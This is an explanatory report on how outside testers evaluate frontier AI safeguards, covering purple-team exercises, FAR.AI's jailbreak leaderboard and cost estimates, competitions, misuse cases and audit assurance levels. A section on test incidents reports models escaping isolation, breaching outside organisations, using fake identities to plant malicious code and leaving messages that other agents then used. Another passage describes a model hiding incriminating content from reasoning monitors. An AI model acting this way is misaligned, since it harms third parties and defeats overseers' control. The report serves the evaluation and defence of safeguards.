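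OpenAI concentrated on the filters around the model for GPT-5.6, but for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into the model's own refusals. When one layer of defence keeps failing, another may well need strengthening, though OpenAI does not attribute the change to AISI's results.

Joint work can also begin before a safeguard exists. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a filter for nuclear misuse that the company developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration and now runs on Claude's traffic. The partnership combined the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons, which Anthropic lacked, with Anthropic's engineers and access to Claude conversations.

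In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, while OpenAI and Anthropic continued their agreements with CAISI under renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These evaluations need not be purple-team exercises, since CAISI could measure what a model can do without helping to repair its safeguards.

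Private groups do similar work on internal systems. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reported gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI has since widened that coverage.

### Two accounts of FAR.AI's work on GPT-5

OpenAI also had FAR.AI test ChatGPT Agent for 40 hours over two weeks and, later, GPT-5 for 80 hours in one week. FAR.AI found three weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, each of which could be used to get past some layers of safeguards but not all. It concluded that ChatGPT Agent resisted biological misuse better than other models it had tested comparably, but warned that it relied heavily on a single kind of monitoring.

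OpenAI and FAR.AI describe the GPT-5 result differently. OpenAI reports in the system card that a "potential end-to-end attack" got past the monitoring but made the model's answers much worse. It says FAR.AI found no attack that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality answers. FAR.AI writes in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a newsletter published a few months later, that it "managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before release.

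Both accounts could be accurate. "Real-time safeguards" excludes account reviews and bans, which happen later, and an attack can get past every filter and still produce poor answers. But the two accounts give quite different impressions, and neither includes the information needed to resolve the difference, which is how much of the model's ability survived the attack and whether FAR.AI tested the repair.

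FAR.AI's and OpenAI's accounts of the repairs also differ in emphasis. FAR.AI describes one vulnerability, while OpenAI discusses the findings as a whole, saying that it was acting on some and would strengthen the system after release. A shared log listing each fault's severity, fix date and retest result would let readers match the two accounts.

FAR.AI's failure to find a high-quality attack that beat every layer is weaker evidence than it may appear. If successes occur at a steady random rate, as assumed earlier, 80 hours without one supports only the conclusion that a success takes at least about 27 hours on average. AISI found a jailbreak of GPT-5 that beat every layer. OpenAI describes FAR.AI's as making the answers worse, but does not say the same of AISI's.

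### How well the method's claims hold up

Supporters of purple teaming say that cooperation finds faults faster. The GPT-5 results are consistent with this. OpenAI hired 19 people with biology doctorates to attack the model through its API for about 380 hours in total. They filed 46 reports. OpenAI judged that three contained information practically useful for making a weapon, but the monitor would have blocked all three. AISI, which had inside knowledge, did get past the monitor.

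But AISI's testers also had different skills and had been studying the safeguards since May, so access may explain only part of the difference. The GPT-5.6 results are also hard to compare. FAR.AI's tests for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. AISI found one in every round, but it tested pre-launch versions, which OpenAI then repaired. A fair comparison would give two equally skilled teams the same version and the same number of hours, and share inside knowledge with only one of them.

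The second claim, that cooperation shows whether detection works, is partly right. Matching attacks with logs shows whether a monitor raised a flag, but not how staff would respond on an ordinary day. OpenAI argues that anyone developing AISI's attacks on the live service would have set off many flags and eventually been banned. That prediction is reasonable, but the exercise did not test it because AISI worked with bans switched off. The prediction also does not cover someone who obtains an attack that another person has already developed.

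OpenAI did test bans in a separate exercise. For two days it sent the traffic of ChatGPT Agent's red-teamers through its normal enforcement process. Every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned them. This is better evidence than a prediction, but OpenAI does not report how long the bans took, how many innocent users were in the same queue, or whether the reviewers knew about the test. A secret phase like the one in TIBER-EU would ensure that they did not know, but no published account of the AI exercises describes one.

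Cooperation can also produce defences that fit the attacks the teams already know. The short list of open faults left after a find-and-fix exercise can therefore look more reassuring than it is. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* objects that once OpenAI had fixed what its testers found, it was unclear how hard the next vulnerability would be to find. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 shows that this is a practical problem. The objection is strongest when a company reports only a count of patched flaws. The company could largely answer it by also reporting how many hours it took to find each new flaw in each round, provided that the testers' skill and access stayed about the same.

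The choice of harm also limits what the test can show. Davies says that, on one model, AISI needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The difference reflects how much companies have invested in protecting against biological misuse. A purple team that agreed to examine only biology would have tested the best-defended part of the product.

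New attackers can correct for some of this. A month after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI invited outside researchers to find one prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical test questions (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). People who had not spent months discussing the safeguards with OpenAI's engineers were more likely to try something the engineers had not considered.

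The companies took part in all of these exercises voluntarily and decided what access to give. For ChatGPT Agent, CAISI and AISI used requests that OpenAI supplied, so they could miss a harmful topic that OpenAI had overlooked. OpenAI also chose to release GPT-5 while it was still patching the jailbreak that got past every layer. That decision may have been right, given how much work the attack took, but no outside test manager had the power to reject the exercise as incomplete.

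UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives outside evaluators two roles, checking companies' claims and helping companies improve. These roles can conflict in purple-team testing. A team that has spent months advising on a fix may find it hard to judge that fix impartially, so different people should run the final test.

Purple-team results do not measure how an ordinary attacker would fare. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning and never gets banned has large advantages, so what takes that tester five hours might take an outsider weeks. Nobody has published a rate for converting one to the other, and it probably varies between attacks. A real attacker may also have advantages that the testers lack, such as more time or a method someone else has already found. To estimate an outsider's chances, a company has to give skilled people ordinary accounts, leave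 every safeguard on and tell them nothing about how the safeguards work.

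## Evidence from deployed systems: outside tests and real misuse

Most of the tests described so far relied on a developer's cooperation. FAR.AI took a more independent approach for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026). It used four companies' APIs to run the same attacks on their flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

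### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These blocks can form more than 100 million attacks. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. All 1,500 attacks were static. Some included follow-up messages, but FAR.AI wrote these in advance and did not adjust them to the model's replies.

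The attacks covered five risk domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattack. FAR.AI wrote 72 harmful requests for each domain. Half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and half stated a harmful purpose openly.

Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If the attack worked on at least four, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests. If it worked on half of those, FAR.AI tried it on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

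| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the red-teamer's attacks were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random attacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. The red-teamer did not tailor the attacks to any one model, so someone who concentrated on Grok or Gemini could probably do better. But the red-teamer's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so expertise did not expose new kinds of weakness.

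Biology was the exception to the poor results. Random search found no universal jailbreak in that domain for any of the four models. Ten of the red-teamer's attacks worked on biology requests to an earlier model, Grok 4.3, but none worked on biology requests to Grok 4.5. xAI had evidently strengthened its safeguards only for biology, since Grok 4.5 was about as weak as its predecessor, or weaker, in the other four domains.

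Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, offers two explanations in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. The first is that companies started with biology, and safeguards take about a year of work before they are ready for production. The second is that dangerous requests are easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry, where the sensitive part is manufacturing and much of that knowledge has ordinary industrial uses.

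When FAR.AI sent openly malicious requests without a jailbreak, all four models refused nearly all of them. Once a jailbreak worked, though, stating a harmful purpose made little difference to the models' responses. A company that tested only requests without jailbreaks would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the four models.

### What the dollar figures measure

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that the random search cost about $3,700 in total for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

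An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and ten variations on one idea are less useful to a searcher than ten different ideas. FAR.AI therefore also estimated what a thrifty attacker would spend to find a first universal jailbreak and be confident that it was reliable. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise tests it on up to 103. In simplified notation, the expected cost is:

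Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × r

Here c is the average price of one request, s is the share of candidates that pass the first check, N is the number of candidates, W is the number expected to pass both checks, and r corrects for near-duplicates (1 if the successful candidates are all distinct, higher if they resemble one another).

In an invented example, a request costs 5 cents, 10% of 1,000 candidates pass the first check, 20 should pass both, and r is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 17.5 requests per candidate, which costs about 88 cents, and goes through 50 candidates for each success. Each success therefore costs about $44, or about $66 after multiplying by r.

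Timm and colleagues give these estimates for random search:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

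The two methods rank the models in the same order but differ on Grok's weakest domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* names cyber, at a simple average of $24. Under the second method, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. One likely reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were similar to one another or barely reliable enough to count, and the second method discounts both kinds. The finding that Grok is cheap to break is solid, but the exact price depends heavily on the method.

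The $14,200 figure cannot show whether Fable 5 is stronger than Sol, or whether either is stronger than Grok on biology, because every domain where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak gets the same figure. In those domains, W is close to zero and the formula gives a cost that grows without limit. FAR.AI instead sets W to about three, using the same rule for tests with no successes as in the earlier example of 1,000 failed attempts.

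The $14,200 figure is a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on an attacker's average cost, although FAR.AI describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have about a one-in-ten chance of succeeding for $1,500 or less. The bound also applies only to attackers who draw combinations at random from FAR.AI's pool.

All of these figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they cover API fees but not labour. FAR.AI recommends reading them as a measure of relative difficulty.

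### Which safeguards the attacks faced

FAR.AI's attacks had to get past each model's refusal training and any filters its developer runs on API traffic. The filters seem to have mattered a great deal for Sol. When OpenAI attacked Sol without filters, using prompts designed to beat its earlier models, Sol refused only 10.3% of severe biology requests and 59% of cyber ones. FAR.AI used different attacks, so the results are not directly comparable, but refusal training alone probably does not explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol.

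The test did not cover chat apps, coding agents or versions for vetted users. It also shows little about account bans, since the cost formula has no term for losing an account. Bans could matter, because a company that watched its accounts closely would have many chances to notice an attack. An attacker using FAR.AI's random search on Grok would try about 16 combinations for each universal jailbreak. Each combination would be tried with eight dangerous requests in each of five domains, for a total of more than 600 requests.

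Gleave doubts that bans are currently much of an obstacle, because resellers make it cheap to get another account. He suggests a minimum deposit, which would make each lost account more expensive without requiring customers to identify themselves.

The most important omission is adaptive attacks, which can work where static attacks fail. FAR.AI left them out because each one requires a long search against the live model, which would have been too expensive across so many requests. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and its testers later broke pre-launch versions of GPT-5.6 in every round. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's current safeguards, which is a much higher barrier than $58.

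OpenAI may also have had an advantage because FAR.AI had privately tested two earlier OpenAI systems. OpenAI could therefore have fixed vulnerabilities to some of the methods FAR.AI later used in the public test.

FAR.AI's automated graders could have missed some jailbreaks. Staff checked 600 replies by hand and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. In biology, the graders missed 33%. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% cut-off. The misses can't have been spread that evenly, because the graders also missed 27% in explosives and FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks there. But the clean results in biology are less certain than those in cyber, where the graders missed 11%.

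FAR.AI checked that the answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. Jailbreaks can make a model less accurate. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that accuracy fell by up to 92% when they jailbroke a model trained to refuse mathematics questions. More recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss of accuracy in newer frontier models, so errors caused by jailbreaks are unlikely to provide much protection against misuse.

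### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques can reliably elicit usable help in the five domains. Fable 5 and Sol resisted every attack in the test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

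Meeting the standard is weak evidence of security, because the standard does not cover adaptive attacks or many kinds of harm. Failing it is much more informative, because it requires only defences that other developers have described publicly and already use in their own products. A company that fails cannot reasonably blame immature science, at least for the attacks the standard covers.

FAR.AI recommends several layers of safeguards, including filters on requests and replies, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before the user sees an answer. Gleave would start with the reasoning monitor, because even a jailbroken model tends to write out what it is about to do. Such monitoring may become less reliable, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

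The leaderboard scores only harmful requests, so a company could improve its position by blocking more harmless ones. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, Anthropic's filter classified the question as biology and passed it to a weaker model. A ranking that also counted such cases would be fairer to companies that try to restrict only harmful requests.

Before publishing, FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted copy of the report so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Developers have responded differently to FAR.AI's past findings. According to Gleave, one said fixing a serious universal jailbreak was "not on our roadmap", while another treated a similar finding as its top priority.

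### Gray Swan's results for newer models

OpenAI and Google have released new models since July, and Gray Swan has tested several of them. Its tracker gives these success rates per attempt.

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI is ahead of Google, as it was on FAR.AI's leaderboard. But all three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, whereas biology was the best-defended domain in FAR.AI's test. The two tests used different models and questions, which may fully explain the discrepancy. Or biology safeguards may stop attacks from working reliably but still let some through, and Gray Swan would count those occasional successes while FAR.AI would not.

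Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In the one held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times (2.8%). The success rate was 0.3% for the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% for the least resistant, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. The 2.8% therefore combines many people who never succeeded with a much smaller group who succeeded repeatedly. A company worried about skilled attackers would learn more from the second group's success rate.

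### AISI's record of expert hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares how much time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for each of two leading systems released six months apart. For the first, a tester took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness that unlocked help with biological misuse. The second required a new attack that took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects that a novice would need far more time.

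The comparison is good evidence that much stronger safeguards were possible by 2025. It is weaker evidence that any one company's safeguards were improving, because AISI does not name the systems and they may come from different companies. AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection and faster work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

It found that the progress was uneven. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Safeguards outside biology were often much weaker, and models occasionally answered malicious requests without any jailbreak. Models whose weights anyone can download were especially hard to protect.

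More capable models were not noticeably safer. When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The effort a company put into its safeguards seemed to matter much more. FAR.AI's results fit this well, since all four models it tested were flagships and two failed badly.

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and they produced answers almost as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards. AISI still considers strong safeguards worthwhile because they delay easy access to dangerous abilities. If that delay lasts a year, governments and defenders can use the time to prepare.

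### Why the three measures do not share a scale

| | FAR.AI | Gray Swan | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | API fees | Success rate per attempt | Expert hours |
| Attacker | A program combining known methods | Attacks collected from public competitions | Specialists, sometimes with inside knowledge |
| What counts as success | A method that works on at least 75% of requests in a domain | One harmful answer | A method that works across many requests |

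No formula can convert these measures into one another. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks on each of two models. On the first, 20 attacks always work and the other 980 never do. On the second, every attack works 2% of the time. Both models have a 2% success rate per attempt, but FAR.AI would find 20 universal jailbreaks for the first model and none for the second.

Converting AISI's hours into dollars does not make its result comparable with FAR.AI's, because AISI's tester could adapt to each reply while FAR.AI's program could not, and FAR.AI counted no labour. At $200 an hour, AISI's seven-hour jailbreak would cost about $1,400 in labour, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower bound for Fable 5 and Sol, but this does not mean that the system AISI tested was ten times weaker.

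Test results can also depend on when the test is run. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on its biology test change from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that companies are adjusting their safeguards. Two testers who used identical methods a week apart could therefore get different results. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is still no agreed way to judge these safeguards or compare them across models.

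The rankings are easier to compare than the numbers. When two groups using different methods both find OpenAI's models harder to break than Google's, the choice of method probably doesn't explain the ranking.

### Misuse by real attackers

People have already used AI models in serious crimes and attacks. Cognitive Revolution reports that Google detected and disrupted an attacker who had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. In 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, which Timm and colleagues cite as an example of states using models for cyberattacks. In both cases a company caught the attackers only after AI had helped them, so these are successes for detection more than for prevention.

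Other cases came to light without help from an AI company. The soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used AI to plan the explosion. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found that the terrorist group Boko Haram had used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and that its cells were training one another to jailbreak the models. A Florida lawsuit's allegation that ChatGPT helped mass shooters is much weaker evidence.

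Companies have put most of their effort into safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks, but in the Boko Haram case the group wanted explosives. For explosives, FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost $164 for Grok 4.5 and $316 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Restrictions on who may use a model have also failed. Anthropic bars people and organisations based in China from opening Claude accounts, yet Gleave says everyone he knows there has one. This is one person's anecdote, but it fits his account of bulk resale of access. A safeguard that depends on knowing the customer will often fail if someone else opened the account.

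The jailbreak that prompted US export controls on Fable 5 in June 2026 also led to an unusually public dispute. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow, that every deployed model has such weaknesses, and that the jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The security company F5 (2026) explains that Anthropic had to shut down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The US Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days.

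If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak's scope, FAR.AI's leaderboard would not have counted it, because the leaderboard includes only universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak may still be enough for an attacker with one specific aim. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, about two weeks after Anthropic added a classifier to block the reported technique, so Fable 5's good result is for the repaired system.

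These cases can't establish how often safeguards fail, because they include only detected misuse. A count of published cases can also mislead. Suppose two companies each have 100 customers trying to build weapons. One company detects and reports 60 of them, while the other detects and reports five. The second company's report looks more reassuring, although its monitoring is much worse.

Companies also choose which cases to publish, and they can rarely tell whether the attacker would have succeeded without AI. A case can show that a safeguard failed at least once, which is useful if the company had claimed it could not fail, but not how many similar attempts the safeguard stopped.

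Independent research could help estimate how many cases a company misses. If researchers found 20 cases without using the company's data, and the company had already detected five of them, it would probably be catching about a quarter of all cases. That estimate would be too high if both the researchers and the company were most likely to find the most conspicuous cases. The Cambridge study is the kind of source this comparison would need.

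### When models under test attacked outsiders

In the summer of 2026, models being tested for hacking ability attacked real organisations. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Gleave stresses that Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. He sees the incident mainly as a failure of control and internal monitoring, since OpenAI had removed the models' cyber safeguards for the test. He also thinks OpenAI's security was probably no worse than a typical American company's, which suggests that ordinary good practice is no longer enough to contain such models.

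Anthropic revealed at the end of July that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies. Days later, AISI, whose job includes checking developers' safeguards, reported an incident involving its own systems. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that on 28 July AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. AISI found that AI agents working on a cybersecurity challenge had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

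AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to persuade its maintainer. Another left public messages offering to work with other agents, and those agents found the messages and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI believes nobody was harmed.

The two best-documented incidents are evidence about different safeguards. OpenAI's models got through barriers it had built. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so its agents did not have to break out of anything. It had also set them nearly impossible tasks, had not told them to avoid social engineering, and had no monitoring that could stop a run in progress. Its incident therefore provides evidence about the models' restraint and AISI's supervision, but little about isolation. Neither incident tested the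 filters that customers face, because the testers had turned off cyber safeguards in both.

AISI had reported a warning sign in April: an agent in an isolated environment on its research platform had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite AISI's initial countermeasures. After the July incident, AISI concluded that evaluators should grant internet access only when a test needs it, watch tests as they run, and assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions.

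At first AISI could not tell when the agents had understood that they were acting in the real world, or how far they believed the scenario was fictional. In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, a further study of why Mythos 5 had pursued its attack. If a model attacks because it mistakes a real target for part of an exercise, clearer instructions may help, but if it knows that the target is real, evaluators need tighter controls and developers need to train the model better.

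The evidence on GPT-6 Astra's restraint is mixed. OpenAI reports that Astra stays within its authorised limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and that it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But in September AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had. Both findings could be correct, because most coding tasks give a model no reason to attack anyone. A low rate of misbehaviour on such tasks is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when a task is nearly impossible and an attack would help finish it.

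## Third-party verification and what follows a finding

AISI could challenge OpenAI's favorable account of Astra's restraint because it had run its own simulations. Outsiders need logs, internal documents and special access to the model to check a safeguard more closely, and the developer controls all of these. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), this control lets frontier companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

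### Who tests, who pays and who publishes

Government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, so they do not depend on developers' fees, but they need developers' permission to see anything that ordinary customers cannot. UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are, so it may tell ministers much more than it publishes.

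Some non-profit evaluators also avoid fees. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it model access and free usage. It carried out 12 of the 15 model evaluations on its list in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, so METR did not need permission to evaluate them.

Commercial testers usually work under contract to the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls this "second-party" evaluation and reserves "third-party" for evaluators with no conflict of interest. Much of what companies call third-party testing would not meet that definition. Fully independent testers can publish what they like, but they generally see only what a customer sees, as FAR.AI did when it compiled its leaderboard.

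The pool of outside evaluators is small. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers did 68% of them internally. The same few outside organisations work with several developers, and some receive money from the companies they help to evaluate. The study could count only disclosed funding, so there may be more such links.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. For example, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to evaluate how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee.

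Control over publication varies even for a single evaluator, and the terms differed across three METR reports from 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered misalignment, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) covered AI that speeds up AI research.

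| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the developer could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Non-public information from four companies | Companies had no right of approval, but METR left some non-public details out |
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation | The model for ten days, plus Anthropic's own data | Review and edit; METR signed off the final version |
| Misalignment review | Anthropic's internal Risk Report and nothing else | Veto the review or redact any part; Anthropic did neither |
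| Automated research review | A private version of the report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

Even undisputed redactions can confuse a reader. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that METR removed some supporting context from the Frontier Risk Report without marking each gap. METR did state that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

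A company's veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose an evaluator writes ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and the company blocks three of the critical ones. Readers see six favourable reviews and one critical one, and every published review could truthfully include a statement that the company redacted nothing. Readers would need to know about the three blocked reviews to judge the published ones.

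### Four levels of assurance

How much a favourable finding proves depends on what the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. It defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. At each higher level, the auditor examines more of the company and relies less on its word.

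| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company provides | Conclusions about a particular system, if that information is accurate | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer company statements | A broader judgement of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
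| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and a view of all relevant systems and processes | Greater confidence about the whole company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to expose deliberate deception | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

In the invented biology filter example, an AAL-1 auditor might attack the version the company supplied, assume that customers get the same version, and conclude that the filter meets the target. An AAL-2 auditor could inspect deployment records and interview staff, and might discover that the coding assistant runs without the filter or that nobody reads the alerts. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company had secretly prepared a stricter filter for the test.

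Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine companies as a whole because a test of one model or component can miss the source of the risk. Depending on the level of the audit, an auditor might need the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of safety decisions, or interviews with staff. They also want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically if any of them changes. Under that rule, the laboratory's approval of the biology filter would have lapsed on the day the company replaced the model.

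A tester's level of access matters most when the safeguards appear to hold. FAR.AI needed no privileged access to prove that Grok 4.5 was easy to jailbreak, because a working jailbreak is sufficient evidence. But when FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, it could not check whether Anthropic had other products with weaker filters.

Most third-party assessments fall below AAL-1 because, according to Brundage and colleagues, they use only public information and products. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 seems to fit AAL-1, since METR had some non-public information but got most of it from Anthropic. The November review of automated research probably went some way towards AAL-2 because METR had extensive internal data, but it covered only one risk, and AAL-2 calls for a broader look at the company. Brundage and colleagues did not grade the evaluation or the review, so these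 placements are rough.

Several of the listed authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organisations that would presumably get more work if developers adopted the proposal. The paper states their affiliations and warns that not every author endorses every claim. It also proposes demanding rules for auditors, who would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

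### What developers want from outside assessors

The developers' own industry body has a more modest idea of outside checks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives them three functions:

- **Confirmation:** outsiders repeat the developer's tests, review its methods, or check whether its evidence supports its conclusions.
- **Robustness:** outsiders use methods of their own, including attacks on the safeguards.
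- **Supplementation:** outsiders lend the developer expertise or extra staff.

Supplementation can be very useful, but it is not verification. A biologist who helps a company write its test questions improves the test but does not check the result. Developers who thank "third-party experts" in a system card should therefore make clear what those experts did. The Forum also counts some work by a developer's own staff as open-ended assessment, if they are sufficiently independent of the teams running the main tests. Such internal work may be good practice, but it isn't third-party verification as defined here.

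The Forum says that outside assessments complement internal processes and do not replace them. Developers choose when to bring assessors in and how deeply they assess, and give them "only the minimum information necessary". This limit makes sense for security, because an assessor's laptop is one more place from which someone could steal secrets. But developers and assessors don't always know in advance which information will be necessary. If OpenAI had given AISI only the filter, for instance, AISI would probably have missed the text that bypassed moderation in ChatGPT Agent.

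OpenAI went further in September 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. It set out four areas for outside review and seven principles for how that review should work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test*). OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion that evidence can test, stated with its conditions, assumptions and limits. A safety case built from such claims must also state what risk remains.

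One of the four areas is safety cases. OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether the evidence is sound, whether its teams followed the conditions in a safety case, and whether its training rewards deception. Checking teams' conduct is an advance on reviewing only their documents. Another area is safeguards. Assessors would have "grey box" access, meaning partial inside knowledge, and would test whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and stop the model from giving attackers significant help with cyber or biological harm. OpenAI also wants authorised tests under realistic operating conditions, including of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes. The Astra card had no published results for either kind of test.

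Under the principles, developers get time to fix faults before assessors publish and may request redactions. Computer security researchers commonly work similarly. The delay is clearly sensible for a jailbreak that still works, since early publication would give attackers the method. It works best with a fixed deadline, because otherwise a developer could keep a finding private until it had replaced the model, and then dismiss the finding as out of date. A delay should also improve the report, because the assessor can describe the fault, the repair and the retest together.

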